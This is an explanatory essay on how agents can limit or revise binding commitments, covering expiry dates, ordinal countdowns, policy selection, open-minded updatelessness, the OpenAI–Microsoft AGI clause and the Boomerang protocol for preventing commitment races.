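The two sides could try to renew the deal, but the odds may have changed by then. A side with a 99% chance of winning will want at least 91% of the resources. Suppose the odds are sure to reach 99 to 1 by year ten, each side is equally likely to be ahead, and they will split whatever surplus remains. Before they know who will lead, each side would value that prospect at about 2,050 units, which is much better than 100 but less than half of what a lasting deal would give them.

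Forethought warns that if one side has grown stronger by the time an agreement expires, it will get better terms in the next negotiation. Both sides may therefore race for the stronger position as the end approaches, and the original deal could break down. The paper still suggests expiry dates as a way to make agreements more modest and easier to accept. A first deal might cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with a promise to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. This protects the parties from signing away things they do not yet understand, but leaves later resources to whoever is stronger.

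Another suggestion is that the parties agree in advance to cancel a deal, whatever the date, if a chosen future AI model judges that they seriously misunderstood the terms, given what they could have known at the time. A country that simply lost the gamble could not cancel the deal on this basis. This protects against error without removing the insurance, so it suits these deals better than an early expiry date. But the loser has an incentive to claim that it made a mistake, and Forethought leaves open who should decide and by what standard.

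The paper also proposes capping anyone's stake at perhaps 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. In the earlier example, committing a tenth as much would divide both b and c by ten. The best length would stay the same, but the worst possible loss would be a tenth as large. A cap can therefore protect an agent that cannot safely shorten its commitment.

All this assumes that the winner will keep its side of the bargain. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short summary of the paper, objected that powerful parties have often dishonoured deals. Forethought accepts that a country confident of taking most of the resources would have a strong reason to break the deal. One remedy it considers is for both sides to grow in step, so that each can punish small violations by the other. Cooperation in this repeated game fails if either side can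 secretly prepare a move that leaves the other unable to respond, because the round before that move is in effect the last, even if the treaty sets a later end date.

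## Commitments whose end date is chosen later

An agent that sets a commitment's end date at the start does so when it knows least about how long the commitment will be useful. It could instead commit now and choose the end date later.

AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Abram Demski discussed this idea in the comments under *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019). They had been talking about counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average before the toss, but once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100. Kosoy suggested letting the agent bind itself in advance, so that it could learn from experience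 that paying is worthwhile.

Demski worried that the agent would make "stupid precommitments" before it had learned enough, and suffer from them forever. Kosoy replied that the commitments would have to expire after a finite time. Demski agreed that this would usually work, except where agents race to commit, but still hoped to avoid an arbitrary cutoff. Kosoy then suggested that the agent might choose the cutoff as it went along, as long as it was finite.

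No cutoff helps with a mistake that does permanent damage. Kosoy pointed out that an agent can still ruin itself if its environment contains a trap. For example, if an agent commits for one day to deleting a database and does so, the database is still lost after the commitment expires.

### Counting down from infinity

Demski listed three schemes. The agent could name a time limit, which is the same as a fixed end date. It could name a time at which it will choose the limit, for example by promising in January to announce on 1 March when the commitment will end. Or it could name an ordinal, and then a smaller ordinal at every time step until it reaches zero.

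If the agent can keep postponing its announcement of the end date, the commitment might never end. On 1 March it could promise to name the date in May, and in May it could promise to name it in July. An ordinal countdown lets the agent postpone its choice but guarantees that the countdown will finish.

Ordinals describe positions in a sequence. They start with the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. After all of these comes w, the first infinite ordinal, followed by w+1, w+2 and so on. No ordinal comes immediately before w. An agent counting down from w+2 can go to w+1 and then to w, but its next step must be to a whole number, which can be any it chooses.

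| Step | Ordinal named | Most steps remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Start | w+2 | Finite, but with no known limit |
| 1 | w+1 | Finite, but with no known limit |
| 2 | w | Finite, but with no known limit |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 999 | 999 |
| 1,003 | 0 | 0 |

This countdown must end because only two infinite ordinals, w+1 and w, lie below w+2. After those, the agent has to name a whole number, and a countdown from 1,000, for example, can take at most 1,000 steps. A countdown from any ordinal, however large, must also end, because any collection of ordinals has a smallest member. In an endless countdown, a smaller ordinal would follow each one, so none would be the smallest. Fractions would not work, because an agent could name 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on forever.

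Even so, nobody can say at the start how long the countdown will take. If someone guesses that it will finish within a million steps, the agent can name two million when it reaches w.

A larger ordinal allows more postponements. Starting from w+w, the agent first names an ordinal such as w+50, which gives it 50 steps before it reaches w and has to choose again. In Demski's second scheme, the agent names a time at which it will name the limit. This works like a countdown from w+50 in which the agent must go down one ordinal at a time.

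### What a counterparty can infer

Demski's rule requires the agent to name a smaller ordinal at each step, but it can be any smaller ordinal. An agent at w+2 could name 0 immediately and be free of the commitment. The countdown guarantees that the commitment will end, but not that it will last, so a counterparty has little reason to yield to it.

A stricter rule would make the agent go down one ordinal at a time and give it a choice only at w. The commitment would then last at least three steps, the number needed to get from w+2 to a whole number. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that B would lose 8 by yielding and 2 in each period it holds out. B would lose only 6 over three periods, so whether it yields depends on the number it expects A to name. If B expects a number above 1, it does better to yield.

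A can announce that it will name 1,000, but nothing forces it to do so. When A reaches w, it is in the same position as an agent making a new commitment with a fixed end date. If A names 5, B will yield because it would now lose 10 by waiting. B may foresee this and yield at the start. But A could have got the same result by committing for three periods and then committing again for five. The countdown adds only a guarantee that A cannot keep renewing its commitment.

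B can also take advantage of the delay. Before A names its number, B might commit to holding out for 1,000 periods. If A then named 5, it would suffer five periods of conflict without changing what B does. A does better to name 0 and yield. B can foresee this, so it has a reason to commit first. Revocable demands have the same weakness.

Choosing later gives A some protection. By the time it reaches w, it may have discovered that the commitment was a mistake, or thought of a possibility it had not considered, and it can then name 0. But the guarantee of a finite end alone gives little protection. If A names a trillion and each step takes a second, the commitment will last about 31,700 years. An agent in a commitment race may well name such a number, because a small one would encourage its rivals to wait.

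One remedy is to cap the number that A can name, but then everyone knows the latest possible end date, and the scheme becomes a commitment with a fixed end date and a chance to leave early.

### How much to know before choosing

Knowing more does not always help an agent choose. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen tails will want to end its commitment to pay, even though making it was a good idea. The agent should choose its policy after it understands the game but before it knows how the coin landed.

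*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) addresses this problem using a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time by letting simple trading programs bet on the statements. For a problem of size n, the agent first runs the inductor for f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n, and uses those early beliefs to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for the full n steps, but acts on what it has learned only as the policy specifies.

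Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi, where an odd digit counts as tails. An agent needs 500 steps to understand the game and 5,000 steps to calculate the digit. The table shows what happens for three choices of f when n is one million.

| f(n) | Steps before choosing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| log₂ n | 20 | The agent chooses before it understands the game |
| √n | 1,000 | The agent understands the game but not the digit, so it chooses to pay |
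| n/10 | 100,000 | The agent knows the digit and refuses to pay if it is odd |

The square root works only because of the numbers in the example. If n were 100 million, the agent would have 10,000 steps before choosing, which is enough to calculate the digit. The logarithm grows so slowly that it keeps the agent from learning even much easier facts too soon, but the agent would not get its 500 steps until n reached 2⁵⁰⁰, a 151-digit number. Demski regards this as a trade-off, because a slower function lets the agent ignore more of what it needs to but makes it wait longer for sensible beliefs.

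Choosing early can also make a commitment more credible. Demski considers a predictor with less computing power than the agent. The predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second box containing a smaller sum. When the agent makes its choice, the money is already there or it isn't, so taking both boxes looks better. The predictor cannot reproduce all of the agent's reasoning, but if the agent chose its policy early enough, the predictor can reproduce the reasoning behind that choice and respond to it. The agent therefore gains by choosing early to take one box. A counterparty with limited computing power could check a commitment in the same way, as long as the agent made it with little enough reasoning for the counterparty to reproduce.

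Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick", because it gives no guidance on how to choose f. He would be surprised if there were a principled way to find the right moment, but also if there were nothing formal to say about it. One reader suggested using an even less informed reasoner, stopped after f(f(n)) steps, to decide how to use the one stopped after f(n). Another replied that this protects better against learning too much, but that the earliest reasoner also makes sillier decisions.

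That reader thought the general problem was unsolvable, because the designer would already have to know what the agent should ignore. This seems right, though a designer who knows what sort of deals an agent will face may still find a cutoff that works for those deals. The agent may also be unable to correct a poor early choice. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* acknowledges that the policy is locked in and may or may not be clever enough to look for a better one.

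### Judging a scheme by regret

In the 2019 exchange, Demski compared choosing a commitment scheme to choosing f, and suggested judging such schemes by regret. Regret is how much less an agent earns than it would have earned with the best strategy in some comparison set. If the best strategy would have earned 900 over 1,000 rounds and the agent earned 840, its regret is 60.

A regret bound guarantees that regret will not exceed a certain amount. A good bound grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, if regret after T rounds is at most 2√T, it can reach about 63 after 1,000 rounds and 2,000 after a million. The limit on average regret per round therefore falls from about 0.063 to 0.002.

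Demski proposed choosing a good notion of regret first, then asking whether a commitment scheme helps an agent achieve a good bound on that regret. If regret were instead defined by comparing the agent's commitment with the others it could have made, a scheme that allowed only one commitment, however bad, would produce no regret.

An ordinal countdown does badly on this test if the agent can name any number, since a single mistake can last for any length of time. One possible repair is to limit each commitment to the square root of the number of rounds the agent has already played. An agent could then commit for 10 rounds after playing 100, which is 10% of its experience, and for 100 rounds after playing 10,000, which is 1%. The harm from a mistake would therefore shrink relative to the agent's whole history, unless the agent fell into a trap. However, a new agent would have little bargaining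 power because others could easily wait out its commitments.

Kosoy and Demski disagreed about what the agent should regret. They discussed a repeated version of the two-box game in which the agent cares far more about the current round than about later ones. Taking both boxes makes the predictor leave the closed box empty in the next round, but this agent hardly minds. Kosoy saw no mistake, because the agent gets what it most wants. Demski accepted this if the predictor's first guess was fixed. But if the predictor could see the agent's early reasoning, an agent that predictably took one box would earn more from the first round, and Demski thought a good definition of regret should count those missed earnings. The same question arises in any test of commitments, because much of a commitment's value comes from how others respond to it before the agent acts.

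### Ending a commitment when something happens

An agent can also leave the end date open by naming an event that will end the commitment. The general rule from optimal-stopping theory, the mathematics of when to quit, is that the agent should stop once stopping is worth at least as much as the best plan for continuing.

The earlier commitment gains 1 per period while it is right, loses 4 per period once it is wrong, and stays right for ten periods on average. Its best fixed length was about 2.2 periods, with an expected value of 1.07. Ending it as soon as it went wrong would raise the expected value to 10, and each period of delay in noticing the problem would reduce that by 4.

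| Delay in noticing | Expected value |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 1 period | 6 |
| 2 periods | 2 |
| 2.2 periods | 1.07 |
| 3 periods | −2 |

The event does better than a fixed date as long as the delay is shorter than 2.2 periods, which is also the best fixed length. In this model, the break-even delay always equals the best fixed length, whatever the gains, losses and rate of failure. So if a commitment is worth making only for a short time, an event is worth using only if it can be detected quickly.

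Expecting better information can justify continuing a commitment for longer. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the commitment has already gone wrong. If no more information is coming, the agent should stop, because the expected loss from continuing is greater than the expected gain. Now suppose a conclusive test will arrive in one period. The agent loses 0.43 on average by waiting for it, but there is a 68% chance that the commitment will still be right, in which case the agent can continue for another fixed term worth 1.07. Waiting therefore has an expected value of about 0.30, compared with zero for stopping now.

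This calculation applies to an agent whose commitment affects only itself. When a commitment affects two parties, they may want it to end at different times, so it matters who certifies the event that ends it and who can hasten or delay that event. In the travel contract described earlier, the family gets its refund if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days run out. Neither side controls the consulate, and the time limit applies even if the consulate never replies.

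### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and gained access to most of its technology. According to Data Center Dynamics, the companies agreed that this access would end if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), in line with OpenAI's founding aim of keeping AGI out of big tech's control. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

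OpenAI was trying to build AGI, and its nonprofit board would decide when it had succeeded (Fortune, 2024). The same party could therefore bring about the event, certify it and benefit from it. Microsoft had reason to worry that OpenAI would declare AGI early, and OpenAI could use that possibility as leverage.

The companies reportedly tried to make the test more concrete. According to a news report quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, an undisclosed 2023 agreement set the threshold at systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to measure than general intelligence, but someone still has to judge what a system is *able* to earn. The test also has little to do with the original reason for the clause, since a less capable system might earn far more than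 a very capable one.

By 2025 the two sides disagreed about how close the event was. OODA Loop summarised a report that OpenAI executives, including chief executive Sam Altman, believed they would soon be able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was sceptical. Microsoft also had leverage, because OpenAI needed its approval to restructure as a more conventional company. Microsoft reportedly withheld that approval to get the clause removed, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*.

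Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. Microsoft (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

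OpenAI would also keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, with no fixed end date. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put Microsoft's share at roughly 20%. At that rate, Microsoft would receive $2 billion of every $10 billion OpenAI earned before verification, so OpenAI would still benefit if the panel verified AGI sooner, and Microsoft would benefit from a delay. A third party would now verify AGI, but The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition and the process had not changed.

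Two months later, the two companies replaced the event with dates. Under the agreement that Microsoft announced on 27 April 2026, OpenAI will share revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and the announced terms support that reading.

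| | Who decides whether AGI has arrived | What happens to Microsoft's rights |
|---|---|---|
| **Before October 2025** | OpenAI | Access to OpenAI's technology ends at AGI |
| **October 2025** | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Revenue share ends at AGI; research rights end at AGI or after 2030; model and product rights last through 2032 |
| **April 2026** | The announced terms do not depend on it | Revenue share lasts through 2030, up to a cap; model and product licence lasts through 2032 |

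The stakes have since grown. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the quarter ending 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. A verified declaration of AGI would probably have affected only part of this revenue, since OpenAI had also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. But even that part would have given both companies a strong reason to fight over the panel's decision.

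Fixed dates avoid that dispute, but they give up the protection the clause was meant to provide. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2027, Microsoft will still have a licence to its models for another five years. The companies had other reasons to change their agreement, including OpenAI's need for investment, so the history does not prove that events make bad cutoffs. But it suggests that an event is a poor safeguard when the party it protects may later need the other side's approval for something else.

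## Revising a commitment after discovering an unforeseen possibility

An agent that commits in a hurry may overlook a possibility entirely, such as a rival standard of fairness or an opponent that cannot back down. An end date limits how long the oversight can harm the agent. Designers can also let the agent revise its commitment as soon as it discovers what it missed, but then an opponent may profit by prompting the discovery.

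### Why an agent would ignore what it learns

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) study this problem in a version of Chicken with the payoffs used earlier. Alice's opponent moves first and can predict perfectly how she will respond. If Alice decides only after seeing the opponent's move, she will yield to an opponent who holds firm, because yielding gets her −1 and holding firm gets her −10. The opponent foresees this and holds firm. If Alice's policy is to hold firm whatever she sees, the opponent foresees that and yields, so Alice gets 0.

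An updateless agent, which judges its policies from a moment that Macé and colleagues call time 0, can do better than one that reconsiders at every step. Holding firm against an opponent who has already held firm looks foolish at the time, but a policy of doing so prevents an ordinary opponent from holding firm first.

Some opponents, however, may hold firm whatever Alice does, perhaps because they have odd preferences or have already bound themselves to some standard of fairness. Let p be the probability that Alice's opponent is stubborn. If Alice always holds firm, she gets 0 against an ordinary opponent and −10 against a stubborn one, for an average of −10p. If she yields to anyone who holds firm, both kinds of opponent will hold firm and she gets −1. She should therefore yield if p is above 1/10.

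Suppose Alice knows all this from the start and puts p at 5%, so she plans to hold firm. If she then sees her opponent hold firm, she can infer that this opponent is stubborn, since an ordinary one would have yielded. She still holds firm and crashes, because her policy already allowed for this case and an exception would have invited every ordinary opponent to hold firm.

Awareness growth is different from learning a fact. If Alice has never conceived of a stubborn opponent, her policy made no allowance for one. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities, cannot correct this because it only moves probability among possibilities that the agent already has in mind. Alice needs a new set of starting probabilities, called a prior, that includes stubborn opponents.

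### Closed and open minds

Suppose that Alice expects only ordinary opponents and plans to hold firm. Her opponent holds firm, and it occurs to her for the first time that some opponents might never yield. Macé and colleagues define three ways for an updateless agent to respond:

- A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan.
- An ex ante optimal open-minded agent works out what its prior should have been at time 0, had it been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the policy that this prior recommends, among those that fit what it has already done.
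- An unexploitable open-minded agent does the same unless the revision would let others exploit it. In that case it keeps to a policy that it found acceptable before the discovery.

A closed-minded agent can end up with no plan. For example, it might discover halfway through a board game that the rules forbid the next move it had planned.

Alice has seen her opponent hold firm, so she has good reason to think the opponent is stubborn. As an ex ante optimal agent, she instead bases her decision on how likely a stubborn opponent should have seemed before the game began. If she would have put this probability, p, at 50%, holding firm was worth −5, so she yields. If she would have put p at 5%, holding firm was worth −0.5, so she holds firm and crashes.

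| How Alice decides | p = 5% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the opponent's move | Yields | Yields |
| Closed-minded | Holds firm | Holds firm |
| Open-minded, ex ante optimal | Holds firm | Yields |
| Open-minded, unexploitable | Holds firm | Holds firm |

A discovery can also make an agent firmer. Suppose Alice is worried about conflict and commits to accepting any offer above 20% of a $10 prize. She later learns of Yudkowsky's rule of refusing unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable. If Alice is closed-minded, she must keep accepting $2.10, and a counterparty who knows this has no reason to offer more.

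### How an opponent can exploit a discovery

Suppose that Alice would put p at 20% if she thought of stubborn opponents. An ordinary opponent who foresees this will hold firm to make her think of them. Alice then yields, so the opponent gets 0 instead of −1. Alice gets −1, whereas she would have got 0 if she were closed-minded.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary's best strategy is to make it aware of something, and the agent's revised policy then does worse against that adversary than its old one would have. They show that an agent cannot always be both unexploitable and ex ante optimal. Alice's revision is bad for her when an ordinary opponent has arranged the discovery, but good on average across all the opponents she might have met. When p is 20%, revising lowers her payoff by 1 against four opponents in five and raises it by 9 against the fifth.

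They prefer the ex ante optimal agent for this reason. If Alice accepts her new prior, she has to accept being exploited sometimes, because a policy that prevented this would lose 2 on average instead of 1. She would have made the same choice if she had thought of stubborn opponents at the start.

Kokotajlo, who described the commitment race, objected that agents could still race to influence each other by controlling what the others become aware of. A co-author replied that an opponent can gain only by making the agent aware of things it would have wanted to know from the beginning. That is a fair defence of Alice's choice, but it doesn't remove the incentive to race. If agents like Alice yield, ordinary opponents gain by acting stubborn, and some may bind themselves so that they cannot yield.

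Alice can avoid much of the conflict if she can randomise. Suppose she holds firm 11% of the time against anyone who has held firm, and opponents can predict these odds but not the outcome. An ordinary opponent who holds firm would now lose 1.1 on average, so it does better to yield and lose 1. Alice gets 0 against ordinary opponents and about −2 against stubborn ones.

| Alice's response to an opponent who holds firm | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 60% |
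|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold firm | −0.50 | −2.00 | −6.00 |
| Always yield | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Hold firm 11% of the time | −0.10 | −0.40 | −1.19 |

With this option, Alice should let herself be exploited only if p is above about 50%, rather than 10%. The drawback is that she still crashes into some opponents who could not have yielded.

An open-minded agent may also want to close its mind. Macé and colleagues think that at least one of three conditions must hold for this to make sense:

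- Staying open-minded takes more computation.
- The agent expects that staying open-minded could lead it to beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse.
- Others treat closed-minded agents differently, perhaps because a fixed policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment.

The last condition is the most worrying, because it is likely to hold in a commitment race. A counterparty with limited computing power might be able to check a short, fixed policy but not predict how an agent would react to every possible discovery. The agents under the most pressure to appear committed would then have the strongest reason to give up this protection.

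### How likely is something you have just thought of?

Alice's choice depends on the probability she gives to a possibility she has just discovered. Under one popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, she keeps the ratios between her old probabilities. If she thought there was an 80% chance that her opponent was cautious and a 20% chance that it was bold, and she now gives 10% to the new possibility, the old probabilities become 72% and 18%.

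The rule gives Alice no way to work out the 10%, which is the number she most needs. The old ratios may also be wrong. If Alice thinks of a new tactic that only a bold opponent would try, she may have reason to think her opponent is more likely to be bold than she did before. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction of the general rule gives the right results.

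Macé and colleagues suggest that an agent should instead have principles for assigning a prior to any set of possibilities. For example, Alice might ask what kinds of evolution could have shaped her opponents, and how often each kind would produce a stubborn opponent. They accept that a general procedure would often take too much computation. They think the agent should probably also be able to revisit its commitments if it discovers that its principles were bad.

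A further extension, "really open-minded updatelessness", would have the agent accept any improvement that a maximally wise version of itself would endorse. But the agent has to define wisdom in advance. If it defines wisdom as having a better prior, and later decides that it should not reason with priors at all, its commitment still binds it to the old method.

### Whether learning and bargaining power conflict

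Martín Soto argued in 2024 that this is part of a more general trade-off. An agent that acts on what it learns can respond better to its situation, but others can then influence its actions by controlling what it learns.

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything first and then choosing which information to use. If this choice depends on what the agent has learned, others can exploit it, and if it doesn't, the agent is simply being updateless. There are many positions between using everything the agent learns and using none of it. An agent that might learn three facts can let its actions depend on any combination of them, which gives it eight possible commitments, but it has to choose one before it knows what it will learn. Soto sees open-mindedness as a promising way to choose, but does not think it removes the trade-off.

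Yudkowsky disagreed that an updateless agent should ever fear information. In his view, such an agent learns freely and responds to news as its past self would have wanted. Knowing more could hurt it only if someone punished it specifically for knowing, and that person should end up worse off for doing so.

Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and called the talk of fear a caricature. These agents choose whether to let an action depend on what they learn. Agents with different priors will choose differently, and their policies may clash. Soto also doubted that greater intelligence would solve the problem. A more intelligent Go player finds it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of itself, and bargaining with equals may be similar.

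Yudkowsky's account works well for facts the past self could have anticipated. It helps less with awareness growth, because a past self that had never conceived of stubborn opponents had no wishes about how to treat them. Somebody has to reconstruct what the past self would have wanted, and opponents can interfere with that reconstruction.

### Demski's case for opening the mind

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that a fully updateless agent may never learn what situation it is in. UDT stands for updateless decision theory. In counterfactual mugging, an agent pays Omega $100 on tails because Omega would have given it $10,000 on heads. If Omega came back every week with the same request about the same toss, an updateless agent would pay forever, because each payment was a good bet before the toss. After two years it would have paid $10,400, despite knowing that the coin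 landed tails.

A strange prior can cause worse trouble. Suppose an updateless agent starts out giving a 50% chance to a world run by lizards, who handsomely reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. The agent may refuse Omega's offers on Earth to please the lizards, however much evidence it gathers that they don't exist. A reader pointed out that any agent with a bad enough prior will behave foolishly. Demski thought updateless agents were worse off, because an ordinary agent can at least update on evidence against the lizards. He conceded to another reader that some imaginary worlds would cancel each other out, but he still expected such worlds to influence many decisions.

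One remedy, which Demski calls Eventual Learning, is for the agent to act on old beliefs but gradually replace them with more recent ones. For example, in week t it might use the beliefs it held in week √t. If it learned in week 10 that the coin had landed tails, it would go on paying until week 100 and then stop. Unlike the policy selection described earlier, this method does not lock in one early choice. Demski offers it mainly to show what is wrong with never learning, and does not firmly endorse it.

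Another remedy is to treat the choice as a bargain between the possible worlds. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will make five requests. If the agent maximizes the product of its wealth in the two worlds, as in the Nash bargaining solution, it pays twice.

| Payments | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
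| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Soto objected that nobody can tell in general which updates are safe, because someone might punish an agent for any of them. He thought researchers should study which updates are safe in the actual world. Demski was willing to assume that no such punishment occurs in order to get clean results, as long as the theory still behaved fairly sensibly when that assumption failed. An agent that accepts only some of Omega's offers gets part of the benefit of being updateless without sacrificing everything in one world.

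A second objection is that an agent that updates has a reason to rewrite itself into one that does not. Demski answered in 2024 that no known theorem showed that updateless agents would avoid rewriting themselves either, and that one with a broad, poor prior might well do so because of its ignorance. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results on when several versions of updateless agents keep their properties over time.

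### A guarantee for every hypothesis

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) turns the bargaining idea into a concrete proposal. Its main example is an AI whose designers think it equally likely that people value puppies or rainbows. The AI will learn which within three seconds of starting. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The example also assumes that people care just as much about what the AI would have done if their values had been different.

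| The AI's policy | Average value |
|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 100 |
| Make whatever people turn out to value | 95 |
| Always make puppies | 90 |

An updateless AI makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies. Demski's proposal requires the AI's policy to score at least as well under each hypothesis about human values as an AI that updates would. If some policies score higher under every hypothesis, the AI chooses the one with the largest product of gains. In this example, any policy that scores higher under one hypothesis scores lower under the other, so the AI makes what people turn out to value.

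A reader objected that if people care about both worlds equally, making rainbows everywhere is the right answer. Demski replied that people have one set of true values that the designers do not know, rather than being half in favour of each world, and that they would do better if the AI acted on those values.

The guarantee makes sense for uncertainty about values, but it would ruin Alice's bargaining position. Suppose "ordinary" and "stubborn" are separate hypotheses about her opponent. An agent that updates would yield and get −1 under either. If Alice holds firm with any probability, her expected payoff against a stubborn opponent is below −1, so the guarantee rules out holding firm even if only one opponent in a million is stubborn. Ordinary opponents can then exploit her every time. Treating the two as parts of a single hypothesis would avoid this, because Alice could then weigh them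 by their probabilities. A designer therefore has to decide in advance which uncertainties the guarantee should cover.

Demski also points out that two hypotheses with exactly opposite values block every improvement. If the AI considers a broad enough range of values, each will have its opposite, and no improvements will be left to bargain over.

### Which discoveries should release an agent

*Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a topic page that Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. A designer has to decide which changes to allow.

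One natural rule is that an agent can reopen a commitment when it discovers a new possibility, but not when it only learns a new fact. This gives the right answer for the buyer who has promised to pay for a secret formula. The buyer knew from the start that reading the formula would make it tempting not to pay, so the temptation is not a new possibility and the buyer must still pay.

The driver who sees that the other car's steering has failed is a harder case. Suppose that A can still swerve, had never thought of steering failure, and now judges that it happens once in a thousand games. If B could easily fake a failure, an exception for steering failure would invite every opponent to do so, and A's best policy would have been to allow no exception. If A can see B's wheel come off and nobody could fake that, the exception would not have hurt A, so A should swerve. Whether a discovery should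 release an agent from a commitment depends partly on how easily someone could have staged it.

The test for a staged discovery does not have to be very accurate. Suppose Alice yields only to opponents who pass a test of stubbornness, which stubborn opponents always pass and ordinary ones pass 80% of the time. An ordinary opponent who holds firm gets 0 if it passes and −10 if it fails, for an average of −2, so it does better to yield. With p at 20%, Alice's average is −0.20, compared with −0.40 under the random rule.

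This works only if opponents cannot find out beforehand whether they will pass the test. An opponent that can rehearse it will hold firm only when it is sure of passing, and Alice's average falls to −0.84. Publishing an agent's code makes its commitments easier to trust, but it can also let opponents rehearse.

Neither party is a reliable judge of whether a discovery is real. The agent may want to escape its commitment, and the counterparty may want to hold the agent to it or may have staged the discovery. When it commits, the agent could deposit a sealed list of the possibilities it has considered, so that it cannot later claim to have overlooked them. But an agent that wanted an easy exit could leave obvious possibilities off the list, so a third party would have to judge what the agent could reasonably have thought of, much as in Forethought's proposal for cancelling deals that the parties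 misunderstood. The parties could also agree at the start how the judge should set the probability of anything new, because a judge who put p at 11% instead of 9% would reverse Alice's decision.

A counterparty may also notice something the agent has missed and keep quiet because speaking up would release the agent from its commitment. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) deals with a similar problem in procurement, where a supplier may know of a complication the buyer has not thought of. The suppliers and the buyer can raise such complications over several rounds before the final bids. The lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest price. A supplier may also earn a separate payment, even if it loses the contract, for being the first and only one to bring everyone's combined knowledge into view. A similar payment could encourage counterparties to report what an agent has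 overlooked, but it would have to exceed what they lose when the commitment ends.

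## Waiting periods before a commitment becomes binding

A waiting period gives an agent time to examine a commitment it has published, and to see what others have published, before the commitment becomes binding. If the agent spots a mistake during this time, it can withdraw without asking a judge whether the discovery is genuine. But a commitment has little influence while the agent can still withdraw it, so agents will want to end the wait early or find a way around it.

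*Boomerang* (Sondej, 2023) describes a protocol meant to stop commitment races. The name comes from its version of Chicken, in which a steering wheel thrown out of the car flies back once, giving the driver a last chance to catch it.

### How the Boomerang protocol works

The protocol needs a shared system for registering commitments, such as the Ethereum blockchain or a powerful international body. The system must be able to establish when each agent published its commitment. It enforces four rules:

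- Every commitment has a tentative period of the same length, which nobody can shorten.
- Before the period ends, the agent sends the system a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and it reveals the decision afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
- An agent can make its decision depend on another agent's decision only if the other agent's tentative period ends first.
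- A later committer can offer to let an earlier committer's decision depend on its own. The earlier committer can refuse.

The seal is a hash, a string of characters that a standard formula computes from a message. The same message always produces the same hash, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the message. When the agent reveals its decision, the system computes the hash again and checks that it matches. The agent adds random characters, called a salt, to the decision before hashing it. Without the salt, an opponent could hash every likely decision and see which one matched.

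In Sondej's example, Alice and Bob will crash in three minutes unless one of them swerves. A crash gives each of them −100. A driver who swerves gets −20 for ruined paintwork, and one who drives on while the other swerves gets 10. The tentative period lasts one minute.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Alice publishes a commitment to drive on |
| 0:02 | Bob, who hasn't yet seen it, publishes the same commitment |
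| 0:53 | Bob seals his decision, which is to withdraw if Alice keeps her commitment |
| 0:55 | Alice seals her decision, which is to keep it |
| 1:01 | Alice's tentative period ends |
| 1:02 | Bob's tentative period ends |
| 1:04 | Bob reveals his decision |
| 1:07 | Alice reveals hers, so the system binds her and releases Bob, who swerves |

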